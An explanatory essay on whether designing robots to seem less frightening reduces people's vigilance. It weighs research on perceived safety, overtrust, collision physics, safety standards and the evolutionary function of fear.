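# Does making robots less frightening make people less careful around them?

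## What does it mean to design away fear of robots?

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences that keep people out of their reach. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are usually arms, and are meant to work alongside people without a fence. Delivery robots, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids have also begun to share streets and corridors with people who have no training in how they move. Many people find these machines unnerving, so researchers in human–robot interaction have tried to make them easier to be near through slower motion, softer shapes, friendlier looks and movements that a bystander can predict. Some researchers worry that people who feel at ease with a robot will rely on it too much and take too little care. Others treat the fear itself as a harm that engineers ought to remove.

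For example, a worker might share a bench with a cobot arm that trims plastic parts with a blade. At first the arm moved fast and had bare metal corners, and she kept a step back. Engineers then slowed it down, rounded its corners and gave it a screen with a smiling face. She now feels at ease and leans in to brush scraps off the bench while the arm is still moving. The slower motion gives her more time to pull her hand away, and a knock from a rounded elbow hurts less. But the blade is as sharp as before, and the smiling face doesn't make it less dangerous.

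The actual hazard is the harm the arm can do in this use, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Perceived safety is how safe and at ease the worker feels near the arm, and perceived danger is her expectation that it will harm her. A person may expect no injury from a machine and still dislike standing next to it, so the last two are not simply opposites. Slowing the arm changed both the hazard and how the worker felt. The face is a reassurance-only change, one that lowers fear without changing the actual hazard. Calibration is how closely a person's view of a robot's danger or reliability matches the reality. A reassurance-only change can worsen calibration, or improve it if the person was too frightened to begin with. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) cites earlier work in which people felt less safe than they might have around a robot that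 only avoided collisions.

All of this concerns fear of bodily harm. Employees also fear that robots will take their jobs, and padding a robot's arm won't reduce that fear.

### Fear, anxiety, startle and vigilance

Fear is a response to a particular danger that a person believes is present. Anxiety is a more diffuse unease about what might happen, and it can last when no threat is in view. The worker feels fear when the blade swings towards her, and anxiety if she dreads the shift the evening before. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden event, such as a jerk or a freeze. A hiss of compressed air can startle someone who was not afraid. Near a robot, the jerk may carry a hand into the arm's path, which is why *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats involuntary human motion as a hazard. Vigilance is sustained attention to a possible danger, and observers can see it in where people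 look, how far away they stay and how fast they react.

Much of the dispute comes from how closely one ties vigilance to fear. Fear and protective action can easily occur separately. An electrician who isolates a circuit out of habit protects himself without being afraid, while a person who freezes in front of a moving robot arm is afraid and does nothing useful. But one definition that researchers have used for employees' fear of robots describes it as a response to a situation that a person judges dangerous and takes protective action against. Under that definition, a designer who removes fear also removes some protective action, so the critics of comfortable robots are right whatever the data show.

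Another definition makes the opposite assumption. Matsas and Vosniakos, quoted by Akalin and colleagues, used "mental safety" in 2017 to mean heightened vigilance and awareness of an industrial robot's motion, without fear, shock or surprise. The whole aim of the design is then a worker who is both calm and watchful. Neither definition can settle whether people working beside robot arms can actually stay that way for hours, which is a factual question.

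### How researchers measure fear

*Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), a survey, sorts the methods for measuring how safe people feel around robots into questionnaires, physiological measurements, assessments of behaviour, and devices people use to report their feelings directly.

The best-known questionnaire is the Godspeed series, which dates from 2009. Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, counts it among the most cited and used in the field and reports translations into 19 languages. Its perceived-safety part has three items, which the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists as pairs of adjectives with a five-point scale between them:

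- anxious / relaxed
- agitated / calm
- quiescent / surprised

Respondents rate their own emotional state, not how badly the robot could hurt them or how closely they were watching it. Much of what the field knows about "safe-feeling" robots therefore rests on whether people said they were relaxed. The third item also puts the calm answer at the low end, so researchers have to reverse it before averaging the three. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reversed it, but left the items out of its analysis because they fitted "perceived safety" poorly. The same database, in its *Scales by Category*, gives the Godspeed scale a guideline rating of 23 out of 100.

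Newer studies measure more than mood. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) had people rate a medical evacuation robot after it approached them, with five items on states such as calmness and comfort and a separate item on safety. The safety item ran from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe", which at least allows that a robot can be too cautious.

Researchers can measure bodily signals without interrupting people to ask how they feel. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) tracked stress in people sharing a space with four-legged robots through the heart's electrical activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. But effort or excitement can also raise both signals. Results also vary. Akalin and colleagues could predict people's safety ratings better from physiological data than from facial expressions, but they also cite a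 2004 experiment by Nonaka and colleagues that found no relation between heart rate and the sense of security.

Behaviour is closer than questionnaire answers to what the critics care about, and the two may differ. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people each walk past Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, 32 times. In half of the trials the robot trotted with its legs extended and its arm raised, and in the other half it crept with its legs bent and its arm tucked in. People rated the crouching robot safer, at 3.5 against 3.2 on a five-point scale. However, the researchers found no evidence that people passed closer to the crouching robot when they met it head-on in a corridor. The robot's posture also did not affect who reached the crossing point first when their paths intersected.

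So people who report feeling calmer on a questionnaire are not necessarily less attentive. This result is limited evidence, though. The corridor was 1.2 metres wide, which left people little room to vary their distance from the robot, and the researchers had told everyone not to collide with it. A difference of 0.3 points in feeling may also be too small to change how people move. Distance is only one sign of vigilance, and the trackers people wore on their belts did not record where they looked. Questionnaires can measure attention if they ask about it. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) found in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* that alertness and nervousness are separate, though closely related, parts of how people judge a robot's danger.

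### The critics' argument

The worry has its clearest source in work on trust. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard warn that people who treat a robot as humanlike may feel a false familiarity with it and expect humanlike responses, when the risk may be much higher than they suppose. They recommend that designers, at least in some cases, avoid features that nudge people towards seeing a robot this way. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021), in *Overtrusting robots*, likewise warn that misplaced trust could endanger people both physically and psychologically. Both papers concern trust more than fear, but the argument extends to fear in four premises:

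1. Fear carries information about danger.
2. Comfort design lowers fear more than it lowers the actual hazard.
3. Less fear means less care.
4. The loss of care outweighs what people gain from being comfortable.

The conclusion that such design leaves people worse off depends on all four premises. The first is plausible for a blade but less so for a machine that is merely strange. *Robots in the City* (2026) collected safety judgments about urban robots from 25 people. A man in his thirties worried about humanoids because he had seen a video of one thrashing about as it fell, so his fear carried information about a possible danger. A woman in her fifties wrote only that humanoids do not feel familiar yet.

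Whether the second premise holds depends on the feature. It holds by definition for the smiling face, but it may well fail for the slower arm, where the hazard could fall further than the fear does. The two sides disagree mainly about the third premise, a psychological claim that could be true of some people and tasks and false of others. It also has to hold for the kind of care that prevents injuries, because a worker who becomes less afraid may only stop flinching, which never protected her.

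The fourth premise is a matter of weighing. The total harm from injuries depends on how often a person touches the moving arm and how much harm each contact does. Suppose that slower motion halves the harm of an average contact. The worker then suffers more harm overall only if feeling more at ease makes her touch the arm more than twice as often. If engineers add only the face, an average contact does as much harm as before, so every extra contact adds harm that some other benefit must outweigh. The argument is therefore much stronger against changes that only reassure than against comfort design as a whole.

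### The reply

People who defend making robots comfortable to be around argue that fear is itself a harm. Akalin and colleagues hold that a robot must avoid actions that might cause fear, surprise or discomfort, even when these do no physical harm. They consider perceived safety crucial for people to accept robots and work with them over long periods. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) treats stress and discomfort as psychological harms, on a par with physical ones. Employers in many countries also have legal duties concerning stress at work. On this view, a worker who spends eight hours a day tense beside a robot arm has been harmed even if it never touches her.

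Fear of a robot may also cause the physical harm it is supposed to prevent. The elder-care study, which drew on caregivers, therapists and relatives, notes that an unexpected fright could endanger residents because they are frail. The obvious danger is a fall. Molan and colleagues give the example of a home robot that holds a knife to cut up an older person's food. If it moves too quickly near her, she may refuse its help altogether and lose care she needs. Similarly, a factory worker might watch a robot arm so anxiously that she makes mistakes in her own task.

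These are good reasons to count fear as a harm, but they do not show that comfort has no downside. To rebut the third premise, a defender still needs evidence that people stay careful when they are calm.

Critics and defenders often have different robots in mind, as becomes clear when hazard and fear vary separately.

| | High fear | Low fear |
|---|---|---|
| **High actual hazard** | A fast industrial arm that starts without warning while a worker is inside its cell | A slow cobot with a friendly face and an exposed blade |
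| **Low actual hazard** | A tall four-legged robot that walks slowly and keeps clear of obstacles | A small delivery robot that creeps along a wide pavement |

People have good reason to fear fast industrial arms. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites a Finnish study in which most robot accidents happened when a robot moved unexpectedly against a worker inside its working area. It also cites a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health count of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015. Delivery robots, by contrast, give people little to fear, and one respondent in *Robots in the City* thought such a robot was unlikely to injure anyone.

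The tall four-legged robot resembles the one in the corridor experiment, which some participants called scary or threatening even though it moved at no more than half a metre per second and kept a half-metre margin around obstacles. The case for reducing fear is strongest here, because calming people would bring their feelings closer to the actual risk. Critics have in mind machines like the cobot with the blade, which is what a designer creates by making a frightening, dangerous machine less frightening but no less dangerous.

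### Three routes to carelessness

Carelessness around a comfortable robot can come about in at least three ways, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

Risk compensation means behaving less cautiously because a safety measure has made an activity seem safer. Molan and colleagues mention that crash rates went up after new drivers took skid training, possibly because the drivers felt safer and took more risks.

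Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. Suppose a worker inspects every cut a robot arm makes in its first week, then stops inspecting after a thousand good ones. If the arm still occasionally spoils a part, the worker has become complacent.

Overtrust means relying on a robot to do more than it can, or to do something more reliably than it does. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard trace it to people underestimating the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both.

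The worker at the bench could become less careful in any of these ways. She might know what the padding does and lean closer because of it, which is risk compensation and involves no false belief about the arm. She might stop looking at the blade because nothing has ever gone wrong. Or she might be convinced that the arm will stop for her hand, though it has no sensor that could detect it. Telling her that the sensor is missing would help in this last case, but it would do very little if her attention had drifted.

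The literature separates complacency, overtrust and risk compensation less sharply. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency, a lack of vigilance, from overtrust, in which a person actively assumes that a system can do more than it can. But they also quote a definition by Borenstein and colleagues under which people overtrust a robot when they take risks because they believe it will help reduce them, which sounds a lot like risk compensation.

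None of the three requires a comforting design. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot that contradicted what people remembered, many participants were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected a malfunction. In a simulated fire, people followed a guide robot that had already led them astray. Time alone can also remove fear through habituation, the weakening of a reaction after repeated exposure without harm. *Robot Accident Investigation* remarks that a sizeable portion of people become complacent after long and successful exposure to dangerous things. This matters for the critics' comparison because, if workers get used to an ugly, fast arm within a few months anyway, a friendly face removes at most a few months of fear.

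Aroyo and colleagues set out the fullest research agenda on overtrust, which came out of a workshop with 25 participants in September 2020. They call for a definition of overtrust that works across disciplines, and for research on how deception by robots affects trust and on the role of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in machines. They also want a map of the people and organisations around a robot and their responsibilities, an analysis of liability rules as a way to allocate risk, and education that helps users notice when they trust a system too much. They find Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's advice to avoid anthropomorphism too simple, because a robot that seems more human may also seem more likely to make mistakes.

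The six items do not include fear or comfort, although there is some reason to think they should. When Akalin and colleagues had 27 young adults play a quiz game with a robot that sometimes behaved badly, ratings of perceived safety rose and fell with ratings of comfort, sense of control and trust. If comfort increases trust, a design that calms people could also lead them to rely on a robot too much. The correlation cannot show that comfort has this effect, and the quiz game did not require participants to avoid a physical hazard such as a blade.

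## Which changes calm people, and which also reduce the danger?

Three kinds of design change can make people feel easier beside a robot arm. Slowing the arm, lightening it, limiting its force or padding it reduces the hazard, because a blow does less harm even to someone who is looking the other way. Making its path predictable or flashing a lamp before it moves lets people anticipate its next move. A blow would hurt as much as before, but people can more easily avoid it if they notice the signal and understand it. Painting the arm blue, giving it a face or putting a rounded shell over unchanged machinery reassures people without making a blow less harmful or easier to avoid.

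Some changes belong to more than one class. Padding absorbs part of a blow and also looks soft, and a slow arm is easier to follow by eye. Rounding a metal corner that might strike someone's elbow prevents cuts, but rounding the cover of a base that nobody touches is decoration. A designer therefore has to classify a feature by what it does in a particular use.

### What speed does to a collision

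The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v is its speed. If 10 kg of arm and tool move at 2 m/s, they carry 20 joules. At 0.5 m/s, a quarter of the speed, they carry 1.25 joules, one sixteenth as much, because energy depends on the square of speed. Halving the mass only halves the energy. Slowing the arm or giving the robot a friendly face may make the worker feel safer, but the face does not reduce the energy.

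Padding softens a blow by lengthening the distance over which the arm stops. The average force is roughly the arm's energy divided by that distance. If the 20-joule arm stops within 1 cm of flesh, the average force is 2,000 newtons. Padding that stretches the stop to 3 cm reduces it to about 670 newtons, while slowing the unpadded arm to 0.5 m/s reduces it to 125. This arithmetic assumes that the person can't move away and that her body and the pad absorb all the energy, so it overstates the force in many real collisions, but it shows why engineers usually reduce speed first. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a crash-test study of service robots and personal mobility devices that recommended both absorbent material and a lower speed at impact.

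### How speed and distance affect fear

Slower robots also tend to frighten people less. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, a survey by Rubagotti and colleagues of 114 papers published up to 2020, found that people generally felt safer around industrial arms that were slow and far away. People accepted a faster arm if it was further from them. The survey's figures from individual experiments differ a good deal with the machine and the task.

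| Situation | What people were comfortable with |
|---|---|
| Industrial arm moving in a shared workspace | At least 2 m away, at no more than 0.5 m/s |
| Robot arm handing over an object | No more than 1 m/s |
| Wheeled robot working with a person | About 46 to 80 cm away |
| Wheeled robot near a person busy with something else | Discomfort possible at less than 3 m |
| Small drone flying up to a person | About 1.2 m away, at about 0.5 m/s |

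The figures for the industrial arm come from Arai and colleagues, who measured mental strain with a questionnaire and with the skin's electrical conductance. A designer who followed these figures strictly would have to keep the arm two metres away, too far for a person to share a bench with it. They probably shouldn't be treated as fixed limits. In another experiment, people who had worked with a wheeled robot before stopped an average of 51 cm from it, compared with 73 cm for newcomers.

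People approached by a wheeled robot mostly preferred it to come from the front left or front right, and disliked it coming from behind. They were also uneasy when it blocked their path or was on course to hit them. People are more comfortable when a robot following them stays at their side, probably because they can see it.

People are not always more comfortable with a slower robot. When a robot handed people a bottle at three different speeds, they judged the medium speed the safest and most comfortable. At the lowest speed, they tried to grab the bottle before the robot had finished moving. A change can even make people feel safer while increasing the hazard. In an hour-long hand-clapping game with Baxter, a two-armed robot, people felt safer when its arms were stiffer. A stiff arm may feel steady and controlled, but it usually gives way less when it hits someone.

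### Slowing down as people approach, and limiting force on contact

Speed and separation monitoring is one of the two main ways to keep people physically safe around a cobot. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows as they come closer and stops before they can reach it. The distance needed depends on how far the person and the arm travel before the arm stops. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 2 m/s, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to stop the arm. The person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm 0.6 m, so the system must trigger a stop when they are at least 1.4 m apart, plus a margin for measurement error and outstretched hands. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, 0.4 m is enough before the margin. So people can work closer to a slower arm with the same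 protection.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild. Engineers choose a light arm, cap its speed and the force of its motors, and have it stop when it meets unexpected resistance. They have to consider both transient contact, where the arm knocks a hand that is free to recoil, and quasi-static contact, where it presses the hand against something solid, such as the bench.

Both methods appear in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. Part 2 now contains most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on collaborative robots, and has annexes on separation distances and contact limits. It also covers hand-guided control, in which an operator leads the arm by hand. National standards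 bodies in Europe must withdraw standards that conflict with the new edition by March 2027, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British version.

Part 2 does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, because safety depends on the whole job. It contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The same arm could carry either. Engineers still commonly say "cobot", but a worker who hears that the arm at her bench is a cobot can't tell whether it is safe to lean in without also knowing what it is holding.

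The 2025 edition makes one distinction between robots themselves. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, Part 1 creates a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and sets lighter requirements for their control systems. Most industrial robots should fall into the other class.

### The hazard that remains

Some hazards remain even when both methods work. The worker's cobot has a blade, and a limit on force does little to prevent cuts. Fifty newtons spread over a square centimetre of padding is a firm push, but the same force on a blade edge touching one square millimetre of skin produces a hundred times the pressure. An engineer would have to cover the blade, turn it away from the worker, or stop the arm before her hand could reach it.

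Low speed only partly solves the problem of clamping. Once the arm has pinned a hand against the bench, it is hardly moving and has almost no kinetic energy, but its motors may keep pressing. The danger then depends on how hard they can push and whether the worker can free herself. Hamad and colleagues list clamping among the main kinds of unintended contact, along with secondary impacts, in which the robot's blow makes a person hit something else. The crash-test study they describe predicted severe head injuries from falls after a first collision. A person knocked over by a delivery robot may therefore suffer worse injuries from hitting the pavement than from the robot itself.

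Heavy loads can also slip from a gripper, or strike someone with more energy than the empty arm would. Faults in sensors and settings are harder to see. If a scanner takes 0.3 seconds longer to signal that someone is approaching at 1.6 m/s, that person gets almost half a metre closer before the arm begins to brake. If an installer enters the wrong weight for the load, the controller may miscalculate how hard the arm is pressing. ISO has requirements for setting payloads, detecting faults and checking contact limits. BSI lists edges, trapping, falling or ejected objects and uncontrolled movement among the risks that Part 2 addresses, along with a duty to warn users of the remaining risks.

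None of these faults makes a robot look more frightening. A cobot with a badly placed scanner moves as gently as one with a well-placed scanner until somebody walks into the blind spot, so a worker can't judge this part of the hazard by how she feels near the arm. Her employer has to test for it and tell her the results.

### A robot that adapts to the person next to it

One experiment tested how something close to separation monitoring affects comfort. Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, had 16 people build small Lego models beside a robot arm and hand them over to it. In one condition the arm always ran at the full speed for the task. In the other it slowed to 80, 50 or 30 per cent of that speed as the person came nearer, and changed its path to avoid anyone within 40 cm.

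The researchers present the work as a step towards robots that respond to people's mental states, although this robot responded only to distance. They tracked participants' pupil width, which tends to increase with mental effort, but did not use it to control the arm.

Fifteen of the 16 participants said they felt more comfortable with the adaptive robot, and 15 would rather work with it. Their scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 9.65 to 8.36. Pupil size did not differ overall between the two conditions, although pupils were smaller with the adaptive robot in the first free trial and after people came within about 20 cm of the arm.

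The adaptive arm made people more comfortable and also reduced the hazard. Averaged over time, its kinetic energy was roughly half that of the arm at full speed, and most of the reduction came when people were close. The comfort result is hard to interpret because the adaptive arm was also about a third slower on average. People may simply have liked a slower arm, and the researchers did not compare it with one that ran at a constant two-thirds speed. Three people said they would probably choose the faster robot if they had a demanding target to meet.

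People may also have been responding to what they knew about the robot. The researchers had explained the adaptive functions beforehand, and five participants said they hadn't consciously noticed any adaptation during the assembly task. One felt safer because "I knew, it is programmed to make me feel safer", and took this as a sign that the programmer cared about their safety. That belief was reasonable here, since the arm did slow down and steer away, but someone could believe the same about the programmer of a robot that had only been given a smile.

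Another participant had no problem with keeping a smaller distance from the adaptive robot. Critics worry about this kind of change, though it may have been reasonable near an arm that slowed down. However, the system measured distance from the person's torso, and a hand reaching forward can be much nearer to the arm, so people could not rely on the arm to slow down for a hand.

### Letting people know what comes next

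People feel safer around a robot when they can tell what it is about to do. Arai and colleagues found that advance notice of an arm's movements clearly reduced mental strain. Rubagotti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a robot helped people make a cup of tea. People felt safer when its movements matched what they expected, or made its goal obvious, than when the movements merely avoided collisions. People also felt safer around drones that signalled where they were about to fly. Eyes on a screen can also show people where a robot's arm will go next, if they turn towards that place.

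A signal can also make people less comfortable. When a robot wiped the forearms of 56 people, they were more comfortable if it gave no spoken warning before it touched them. People were also less comfortable around a wheeled robot that adjusted its behaviour to them than around one that treated them like any other obstacle, because they found the adjusting robot harder to predict. Social behaviour that a designer adds to put people at ease may therefore reduce the predictability that was keeping them calm.

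Explaining how a robot protects people also makes them feel safer. This helps them judge the danger accurately, as long as the explanation is true. A worker who has been told that the arm stops when it touches her would be just as calm if the sensor had failed that morning without her knowing.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns robots that people wear. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore a pair of robotic arms on their backs and used them to pass cups and sort packages. A hidden operator moved the arms, in one condition by a fixed script meant to seem autonomous, and in the other by rules each participant had written about where the arms could go and how they should move. The researchers recorded participants' skin conductance throughout.

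Arousal peaked as a robot arm approached and entered the space near the participant's body, and was lower while the arm handed something over, held it steady or withdrew. The participants' own rules lowered arousal only as the arm entered that space, where the median response was 0.25 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.85 under the script. People also rated the arms as safer under their own rules (3.33 compared with 3.00 on the five-point Godspeed scale), but they thought the scripted arms were more intelligent.

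Many of the rules were about seeing a movement coming. Seventeen of the 18 participants wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from their head and face. Participants widely preferred an arm to pause briefly before entering a sensitive area, then move in decisively along a curved path. One reported feeling nervous when an arm crept, which fits the finding on slow bottle handovers.

This suggests that a signal is most useful just before the robot enters someone's space, and that slowing the whole task may be unnecessary. However, part of the difference may be habituation, because people spent time trying out and refining their own rules before the researchers measured their reactions. The script also included occasional deliberate disturbances, which may have made the arms more alarming. The arms had soft pads and limited speed in both conditions, so a reduction in physical danger is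 unlikely to explain why people were calmer under their own rules.

### Faces, shells and sound

The evidence on features that only reassure people is more limited than their popularity suggests. In the clapping game, people found Baxter more pleasant when its face reacted to them, but that doesn't show they felt safer. A driving simulator study provides stronger evidence. In it, 100 people drove either a normal car, a self-driving car, or a similar self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the last one most, although those added features didn't make it any less dangerous.

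Two drone experiments in the survey show why the classes need to be kept apart. In one, researchers gave a drone an oval guard, a face on a tablet and a greeting voice, and people let it come about 30 per cent closer than a square drone without a face, to 1.06 m on average. The shape, face and voice changed together, so the face's separate effect is unknown. In the other, researchers enclosed a drone in a light frame and mesh that kept fingers away from the propellers. All the participants who met this drone came within 45 cm of it, and more than half touched it. Of those who met an unguarded drone, 42 per cent came within 45 cm.

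A designer can't tell from distance alone whether people have become careless. It was sensible to come closer to the caged drone because the cage lowered the hazard, but it would have been a mistake to come just as close to an open propeller because there was a smile above it.

How often people look at a robot is ambiguous in the same way. Rubagotti and colleagues note that people who feel safe typically look at a possible source of danger less often, and researchers use this as a sign that a robot feels safe. A critic would see the same drop in glances as a loss of vigilance. The survey makes only a general observation about gaze, and does not show that people near a comfortable robot miss things they needed to see. The risk of looking less often also depends on the robot. It is very small near a padded arm with an empty gripper, but a worker beside a blade could lose a finger.

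Changes to a robot's sound are harder to classify than changes to its face. Three participants in the Lego experiment mentioned the noise of the faster arm, and one said it sounded dangerous. Drone noise also added to people's stress. Quieter motors would probably help in both cases, though if the machine is otherwise unchanged, they seem to calm people without reducing the danger. But noise also helps people locate a machine. Some people who met a noisy drone said the sound and wind made it seem less stealthy, and people who wore the robotic arms used a soft motor hum to follow an arm behind their backs. Silencing a robot completely may therefore calm people but also remove a warning of where it is. A quiet but audible hum seems a better choice.

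### Humanoids at home

A designer can easily combine all three classes of change in a humanoid robot, for example with foam under a knitted cover, slow gestures and a friendly head. But a human shape doesn't automatically reassure people. When researchers put a mock body on a wheeled base, people rated its behaviour as less comfortable than the bare base's. The humanoid version got the lowest comfort rating of all when it moved at about 1 m/s, and both versions were rated most comfortable at a quarter of that speed.

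Size also had an effect. People let Nao, a humanoid 58 cm tall, come closer than a robot more than twice its height. In this case their feelings probably matched the actual danger, because a small robot usually weighs less and has less far to fall.

A soft cover may mislead people most about the danger of a robot falling. If a 60 kg humanoid topples over and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 joules, more than 370 times the energy of the slow arm at the bench. Not all of that energy would go into a person standing nearby, and thick foam would soften the blow, but a thin knitted cover would do almost nothing. Neither would take any weight off a child trapped underneath. The man whose worry about humanoids came from a video of a fall had noticed a hazard that soft covers barely reduce. A lower weight, a lower centre of mass or a controlled way of falling would protect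 him more.

A buyer also can't rely on the factory standard, ISO 10218. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. A home has children, visitors and pets, all without training. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and Hamad and colleagues list it among the standards influenced by research on pain and injury. To know whether a particular humanoid is safe in a kitchen, a buyer needs tests of its weight, grip, speed and falls, because none of these can be judged by feeling its cover.

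## Does fear of a robot track the danger it poses?

Critics of robots designed to put people at ease assume that fear carries information about danger. If it does, a designer who calms people takes something useful away from them. Evolutionary biology gives good reasons to believe that fear generally tracks danger, but human fear evolved long before robots existed, so it may not track the danger they pose.

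### Fear as a defence

*Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) describes anxiety, including fear, as a defence that natural selection shaped, like the immune system. A vague threat makes an animal watchful and speeds up its heart, while a specific threat triggers a more specific reaction. For example, heights make people freeze, so they are less likely to fall, and predators make them run.

Fear also has drawbacks. A deer that lifts its head every few seconds to look for predators is less likely to be eaten, but has less time to eat. Natural selection should favour more fear only until the added harm exceeds the added protection. Many species on remote islands without predators lost the tendency to flee, and died out quickly once humans arrived and brought predators.

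Losing a defence such as pain can be harmful. Nesse and Schulkin cite people with deficient pain as tragic evidence that pain is useful, and Marks and Nesse note that people who can't feel it die young from tissue damage. The two expected too little anxiety to be harmful as well, but found that almost nobody had looked for such cases, because people who lack fear don't see a psychiatrist about it.

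The closest cases are people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. In 2011, psychologists described a woman known as SM who said she hated snakes, but who held one in a pet shop and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones. Her case suggests that knowing about a danger may not be enough to keep a person away from it. But brain damage had removed almost all her fear of outside threats, which is very different from feeling slightly calmer beside a robot with a face.

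The old fear reactions also differ in how well they protect people from robots. Stepping back helps against a robot arm much as it does against an animal, but freezing, which may hide someone from a predator, does not help against the arm.

### The smoke-detector principle

Smoke alarms often go off when somebody burns toast. Johnson (2013) explains that engineers set them this way on purpose, because the sensor can't always distinguish burnt toast from a house fire, and missing a real fire is much worse than a false alarm. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, including anxiety, pain and vomiting.

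The rule follows from comparing two costs. Let *C* be the cost of reacting, *H* the cost of the harm and *p* the probability that the danger is real. If reacting gives complete protection, it costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs *H* if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is *pH*. Reacting is therefore worthwhile when

*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

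Nesse gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, a person should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. For noises right at that threshold, 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all such responses, but the overall share would be lower because clearer noises come from real lions more often.

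The worker at the bench might lose one minute of work by stepping back and 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks, if injured.

| | The arm would have hit her | The arm would have missed her |
|---|---|---|
| **She steps back** | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **She stays where she is** | 10,000 minutes | 0 minutes |

She should step back whenever the chance of being hit is above 1 in 10,000. If she steps back 10,000 times when the chance is 1 in 2,000, she loses 10,000 minutes but avoids about five injuries, which would have taken 50,000 minutes from her. She is 40,000 minutes better off, even though about 9,995 of her reactions were false alarms. An observer who saw only the false alarms might reasonably think her too nervous. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he couldn't at first believe his own calculations on this point.

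Few reactions protect people completely. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by scientists, Nesse gave a more general rule that a defence is worthwhile when the loss it causes is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If stepping back prevents only half the injuries, the worker's threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000. If she tends to jerk her hand into the blade when frightened, the reaction may cause more harm than it prevents, in which case no probability of injury is high enough to justify it.

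Under this rule, padding that reduces the loss from an injury to 1,000 minutes raises her threshold to 1 in 1,000, so she is right to step back less often. But a smiling face leaves the threshold at 1 in 10,000, so she should step back as often as before.

A warning lamp instead gives her better information. Nesse points out that people can have fewer false alarms without losing protection when real dangers are easier to tell from harmless events. If the lamp reliably lights before the arm moves, she can ignore most of the arm's hisses and clicks. But if the lamp sometimes failed to light and she had stopped paying attention to the other signs, she would be worse off than without it.

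Both sides can find support in this principle. Nesse uses it to explain why doctors can often safely block anxiety, coughing or fever, because many of these responses are stronger than the situation needs. Defenders of less frightening robots could say the same about most fear of robots. But Nesse also warns that blocking a response can, in rare cases, cause severe harm, such as pneumonia when a doctor suppresses a patient's cough too heavily after surgery. The principle covers how readily people should react to a given probability of harm, but not whether they can judge that probability when the danger comes from a robot.

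### Old fears and new machines

There is some reason to doubt that people's fear of a robot tracks the danger it poses. Marks and Nesse argue that people learn to fear ancient dangers easily and new ones slowly. Rhesus monkeys aren't born afraid of snakes, but they learn the fear after seeing another monkey react fearfully to one a few times. They don't learn to fear flowers this way. Few people are afraid of cars or cigarettes, though both kill far more people than snakes do.

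Marks and Nesse also quote a 1935 complaint that it is hard to teach children to fear matches and knives. If they are right, the worker may react more strongly to an arm swinging towards her, which resembles an attacking animal, than to the small blade at its tip. She might then feel much calmer after engineers slow the arm, even though she already feared the blade too little.

This is an inference from a general theory, and Marks and Nesse acknowledged that few studies had tested such ideas on humans. People can also learn to fear new dangers, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Ratings of actual robots are better evidence of what people find dangerous about them.

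### The Perceived Danger scale

Molan and colleagues developed the Perceived Danger scale because existing questionnaires, including Godspeed, focused mostly on emotions. Their definition of perceived danger covers imagined encounters with a robot as well as actual ones.

In the first of four experiments, 340 people each watched one of four videos online. One video showed a four-legged robot walking towards a person, and another showed a large robotic arm flipping someone upside down in a chair. In the other two, a robot touched a girl's cheeks or grabbed a ball from someone's hand. Participants imagined being the person in the video and answered 22 questions on a six-point scale.

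A factor analysis, which looks for questions that people tend to answer alike, sorted the answers into four groups:

- affective states, such as feeling nervous, anxious or stressed
- physical vulnerability, such as how badly the robot might injure them
- ominousness, or how menacing, threatening or intimidating the robot was
- cognitive readiness, or how alert, vigilant and cautious they would be

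The last group matters most to the critics because it comes closest to vigilance. Its correlation was 0.75 with affective states, 0.72 with physical vulnerability and 0.59 with ominousness, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell together perfectly. So people who expected to feel more nervous generally expected to be more alert too.

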